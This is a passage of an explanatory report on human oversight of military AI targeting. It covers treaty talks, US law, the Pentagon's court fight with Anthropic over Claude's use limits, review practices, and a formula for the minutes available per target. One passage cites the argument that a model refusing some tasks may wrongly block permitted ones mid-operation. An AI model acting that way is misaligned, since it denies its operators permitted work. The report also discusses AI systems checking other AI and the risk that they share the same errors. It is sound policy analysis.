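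The conference ended on 21 November with a two-year mandate to develop an agreement and recommend its legal form. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed to 163 states that had called for such negotiations in a UN committee a month earlier, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

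Even a strong treaty like this would not address most of the problems in the earlier cases. It would not cover a strike like the one in Minab, because a person approves the targets that Maven proposes. The general laws of war would still apply, including the duty to verify a target, but they do not specify how long a check should take or how many sources it needs.

Statements on nuclear weapons are clearer about who decides. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. The United States, Britain and France had made a broader commitment in 2022, promising to keep humans involved in all actions critical to "informing and executing" such decisions. The difference matters because software could control everything leaders see without breaching the 2024 statement. In the Soviet satellite false alarm of 1983, the warning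 system failed while leaders retained the right to decide.

An early version of the Political Declaration contained the broader promise, but the final text left it out. In late 2025, the UN General Assembly called for humans to keep control of nuclear command systems that use AI, over the objections of the United States and Russia. Assembly resolutions do not bind states, and nobody outside a nuclear command can check whether its software complies.

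### What Congress has done

The US defence authorisation act for the 2026 fiscal year requires the Pentagon to tell Congress within 30 days if it waives Directive 3000.09. According to AGORA's summary, each notice must give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon or technology, and state how long the waiver will last. The requirement is law, whereas a defence secretary can rewrite the directive. But it only requires notice after the fact. Congress would receive no notice about weapons exempt from review, because they don't need a waiver, and the provision does not cover advisory software.

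The AI Guardrails Act, which Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced in March 2026, would bar the Pentagon from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation, from using AI to launch nuclear weapons and from using it for mass surveillance of Americans. The bill would have no force unless Congress passed it, and requiring human authorisation would not ensure that the person giving it had time to check.

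National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a section in the Senate's draft of the act for the 2027 fiscal year, which Congress had not finished by October. The section would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems, with its own budget and the authority to run operational tests. Tests could be more realistic if the command that fights with the weapons ran them, but the testers would then answer to the officers who want those weapons in service. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has separately ordered the Pentagon to prepare for a similar command by October 2027.

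Some members of Congress have also started to look at the quality of human approval. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a hearing on 16 September said human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions that AI supports.

### Limits set by suppliers

Companies that sell AI to the military can set their own limits through contracts and the way they train their models. In 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic went to court over such limits on Claude.

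In September 2025, the Pentagon insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". According to Anthropic's court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes what followed. On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms, and the company refused. On 3 March, he formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant supply-chain risk. Three days later, the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

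The Pentagon's supporters argue that soldiers must be able to count on their tools. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, writes that a supplier of mission-critical AI creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche argued on constitutional grounds that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company" (quoted in Fox News, *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). In practice, a model that refuses some tasks may also misclassify a permitted task as forbidden in the middle of an operation.

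Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. In court, the company says the law targets hostile foreign actors and that the ruling against it could make almost any contractor a "risk". It also says the Pentagon denied it a chance to respond and punished it for its public statements on AI safety. In an April order, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, instead attributed the designation to the company's refusal to authorise the two uses.

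Two courts have reached different results under two laws. In August, a federal judge in California struck down one designation and found that the department had violated Anthropic's right to free speech. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the government's record as "slim". In September, the appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in the California case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system, while the law in the Washington case covers manipulation by "any person". The majority in Washington accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but held that the test under the law is what the company does, according to ETV Bharat's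 *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

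The June memorandum may matter more than the lawsuits. It tells agencies to ensure that no company can disable a military AI system, or significantly change it without the government's knowledge and approval. It also tells them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, with exceptions of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring reads this as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

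A victory for either side would do little to improve how people check machine advice. Claude helped generate and prioritise targets during the war with Iran. A ban on lethal autonomous warfare allows that as long as a person approves each strike, even if the approval takes three seconds. A supplier would struggle to see how a military uses its model on a classified network, and a military that dislikes one company's limits can buy from another. Contracts can forbid a category of use, but the quality of each decision depends on how the headquarters works.

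### Eight working practices

Researchers, lawyers and military reviewers have proposed many ways to make checks more effective. Eight of them address failures described earlier.

| Practice | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|
| A person records a judgement before seeing the machine's answer | Automation bias |
| The system can answer "undetermined" | A forced label that hides doubt or conflict |
| The display shows where each piece of data came from and how old it is | An old record that looks current |
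| A second, independent source has to agree | Shared errors and double counting |
| Staff recheck the target's identity and look for civilians just before a strike | An early mistake, or a change since approval |
| Commanders limit the number of targets to what staff have time to review | Checks that become a formality |
| Testers try the system in the conditions where it will operate | Accuracy that drops in a new place |
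| The system logs what it showed and what people decided | Errors that nobody can trace or learn from |

Asking staff to make their own judgment before they see the AI's has the best experimental support, although none of it comes from a military headquarters. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several ways of making people think before accepting an AI's suggestions about healthier meals. One was to ask for their own answer first. Among 199 participants, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explaining the suggestions did. Participants liked the most effective designs least, which suggests that busy staff would try to avoid them.

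Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* and found that explanations often made a system more acceptable without making decisions more accurate. Both very technical and very simple explanations could strengthen misplaced trust. Getting people to verify the answer for themselves was more promising. This counts against the common proposal that a targeting system should merely explain its recommendations.

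However, making a judgment before seeing the AI's answer may replace some automation bias with algorithm aversion. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with help from an AI. Those who committed to an answer beforehand were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Judging first also takes time, so it suits reviewing a list of planned targets better than assessing an aircraft four minutes from a ship.

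A system that can answer "undetermined" leaves the hard cases to people. In breast screening, Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2023) trained software to decide whether to trust an AI's reading of an X-ray or leave it to a doctor. On past British cases, this reduced false positives by 25% without missing more cancers. The software learned from patients whose diagnosis was eventually known, but few similar records exist for hostile intent.

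An enemy could exploit the option of referring undecided tracks to staff. If a network follows 10,000 tracks a month and cannot decide about 5% of them, staff have 500 to examine. If jamming raises the share to 50%, they have 5,000, probably just as an attack begins.

The case for showing the source and age of data rests on Minab and on common sense, because nobody seems to have tested it in a controlled experiment on targeting. The display should show when somebody last looked at the place itself, and with which sensor, rather than when the entry was last reviewed. Staff reviewed the Minab school's entry several times without correcting it, so a "last reviewed" date could have reassured them.

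A second sensor that makes the same mistakes as the first adds little, as the example of 10,000 tracks showed. A rule requiring a second source should therefore specify a different kind of evidence, such as the ground radar that Soviet officers checked against a satellite alarm in 1983. A second analyst who starts from the same database entry, or a second language model that reads the same summary, does not meet that standard.

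The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, reviewed the Kabul strike of August 2021 and found that the video had shown a child at the site about two minutes before the missile launch, though he said this was easy to miss in real time. He blamed confirmation bias and poor communication, among other things, and recommended new measures against both, along with a review of how strike teams check for civilians. The case suggests that a final check before a strike helps only if someone is specifically assigned to look for civilians and can easily stop the attack. This is only one case, however, and no published figures compare strikes with and without such a person.

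**Testing on local conditions.** Strong evidence from outside the military supports testing AI in the conditions where it will be used. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested a widely used program that warns hospitals of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, on patients at the University of Michigan. It missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all patients, a much worse performance than its developer's figures suggested. Maven's early models also did badly in new terrain. The June memorandum orders standard methods for testing military AI and plans a test range, but a range at home cannot reproduce every city where a war might start.

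**Logging.** Fogarty's team used the Aegis tapes to show that Flight 655 was climbing. Without such records, researchers still cannot tell what AI contributed to civilian deaths in Somalia. A useful log would include what the system displayed, which data it used, what the reviewer thought beforehand and how long the review took. It would help investigators prevent a new kind of error from recurring, though not from happening the first time.

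### How many minutes for each target?

An essay in War on the Rocks calculates that 1,000 strikes in 24 hours leave about 86 seconds for each targeting decision. This is the average interval between strikes. It equals the time per decision only if one person, or one team working together, handles every target in turn. With several people working in parallel, the time for each review is

minutes per review = 60 × *N* × *H* × *u* / (*T* × *k*)

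where *N* is the number of reviewers, *H* the hours each works in a day, *u* the share of that time spent on reviews, *T* the number of targets a day and *k* the number of people who separately review each target.

Suppose a headquarters has 50 reviewers who work ten hours a day. They spend 80% of their time on reviews and the rest on briefings, breaks and questions from other staff. Two people review each target, and no work carries over from one day to the next. We assume these figures because no headquarters publishes its own.

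| Targets a day | Minutes per review |
|---|---|
| 100 | 120 |
| 430 (average for the first month of the war with Iran) | 28 |
| 1,000 (first 24 hours of that war) | 12 |
| 5,000 (reported capacity with language models) | 2.4 |

Commanders can also start from the time a careful review takes and calculate the staff they need. If each review takes 30 minutes, 50 reviewers can handle 400 targets a day. Reviewing 1,000 would take 125 people, and 5,000 would take 625. The formula also shows that a commander who approves 1,000 targets a day with only 50 reviewers has in effect decided that 12 minutes per target is enough.

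An average review time of 12 minutes can be misleading, partly because the time need not be equal for every target. If 90% of reviews take five minutes, the remaining 10% can take 75 minutes each. But someone has to know which targets are difficult, and the school in Minab looked easy because confidence in its military label was high. Choosing some targets for long review at random would give reviewers a chance to catch errors like this.

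Second, staff can prepare a target list before a war. If the same 50 people review 1,000 targets over 50 working days, each review can take ten hours. Some of the information will be out of date by the time of the attack, so the limit on targets that day should depend on how long the last recheck takes. If one person who has not worked on the target before can recheck it in ten minutes, the staff can recheck 2,400 targets a day, far more than they could fully review.

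No experiment has established how many minutes a good review of a military target takes. Until someone measures this, the formula can't show that a plan leaves too little time.

### Is approval at machine speed a formality?

Critics can also cite the experiment by Holbrook and colleagues, in which people who could not look at the evidence again gave up most of the answers that the machine disputed. On their view, a person who lacks the time or evidence to reject a recommendation adds no judgement by approving it. The approval may even do harm if it leads everyone else to assume that somebody has checked the recommendation, and if it shifts the blame to an officer who never had a real choice.

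Commanders can exercise control before an operation by deciding where and when a system may run, which kinds of target it may propose, and how confident it must be before it raises an alert. They can then test it under those limits. Automated air defences already work this way. War on the Rocks describes them as completing engagements without human intervention, but only within narrow limits that people have set in advance. Setting rules early can give designers months to consider cases that a crew with one minute to decide would not think of.

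But early decisions can be wrong, and the software then repeats them. The people who set the Patriot's criteria for identifying an anti-radar missile made them too broad, and the crews had neither the training nor the equipment to correct them.

Some judgements cannot be made in advance because they depend on what is happening that day. In British targeting, according to a War on the Rocks essay, a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser considers whether it would be wise. The essay gives the example of an enemy commander who is about to leave a compound and may not be found again. The strike would be lawful, but he is in secret talks about a ceasefire, and killing him would almost certainly end them. No threshold set a month earlier could have allowed for talks that had not yet begun. Judgements of hostile intent also often depend on the day's events.

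The essay acknowledges that Western militaries cannot keep their present form of oversight and also gain the full speed of AI. It proposes redesigning oversight, partly by using AI to check AI. One system would propose targets, and another would challenge each proposal on legal, ethical and strategic grounds or remind commanders of similar past cases. This could help, especially with checks that people have no time to do, such as comparing old and new pictures of every building on a list. Palantir's new check on stale intelligence is a simple version. But if both systems rely on the same faulty record, the second may confirm the first's mistake. The essay also warns of a "triage trap", in which software decides which options a commander ever sees, and notes that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time it saved.

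The reply is strongest for narrow tasks that testers can repeat thousands of times, such as telling a ballistic missile from an airliner. It is weakest for intent, because commanders would be setting thresholds for a probability that nobody has calibrated. For planned strikes, both sides tend to neglect a third option, which is to attack fewer targets. A headquarters that proposes targets faster than its staff can review them can delay the strikes until the reviews are done. A ship's crew under attack can't delay, so early decisions about scope and thresholds may be the only oversight that has any effect there.

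### Evidence that would decide it

An experiment could measure how review time affects the quality of review. Researchers would give serving staff a realistic list of targets, some with known errors, and allow one, five, 15 or 30 minutes for each. If staff caught 20% of the errors in one minute and 80% in 15, critics of rapid approval would be right, and a limit on the number of targets would be justified. If they caught few errors even in 30 minutes, extra time would be wasted, and militaries would do better to spend money on fresh data and independent sensors.

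Logs from real operations could show whether human approval changes anything. The rejection rate alone proves little, because reviewers who reject almost nothing may be careless or may have been given an excellent list. To find out which, an independent team would have to re-examine a random sample of approved targets with new imagery and no deadline. If the team found no errors among 300 targets, the true error rate would probably be below 1%. If the error rate among approved targets were as high as in the original list, the review would not have made the list more accurate.

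To test whether oversight before an operation works, commanders would write down a system's permitted area, targets and thresholds in advance, and investigators would later check whether each error occurred within those limits. If most harmful errors occurred when somebody had exceeded the limits, stricter enforcement would prevent them. If most occurred within the limits, as with the Patriot, the people who set them had failed to foresee what the system would encounter, and somebody would still need to be able to stop it during the operation.
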